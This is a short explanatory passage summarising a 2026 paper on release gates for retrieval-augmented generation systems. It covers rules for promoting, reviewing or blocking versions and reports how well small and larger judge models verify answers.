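*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules for a related decision, whether a company should release a new version of a RAG system. The possible outcomes are to promote the version, send it to manual review, block it, or declare it not evaluable. Each local safety rule has its own fail-open or fail-closed setting, and a timeout leaves a visible record. Malformed output from the judge model goes to manual review, and missing evidence never counts as a pass. A live assistant can adopt most of these rules, but its users can't wait for a manual review of every answer.

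A verifier can also run without errors and still judge poorly. Zeloni and colleagues tested the small model GPT-4.1-nano on 1,200 answers. Every verdict was in the right format, but the model separated supported from unsupported answers barely better than chance, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.78 overall, ranging from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the subject. Zeloni and colleagues therefore don't let a verifier block anything until people have tested it on labelled cases from the client's own field, with at least 100 cases for important decisions. They repeat the test whenever the model changes.
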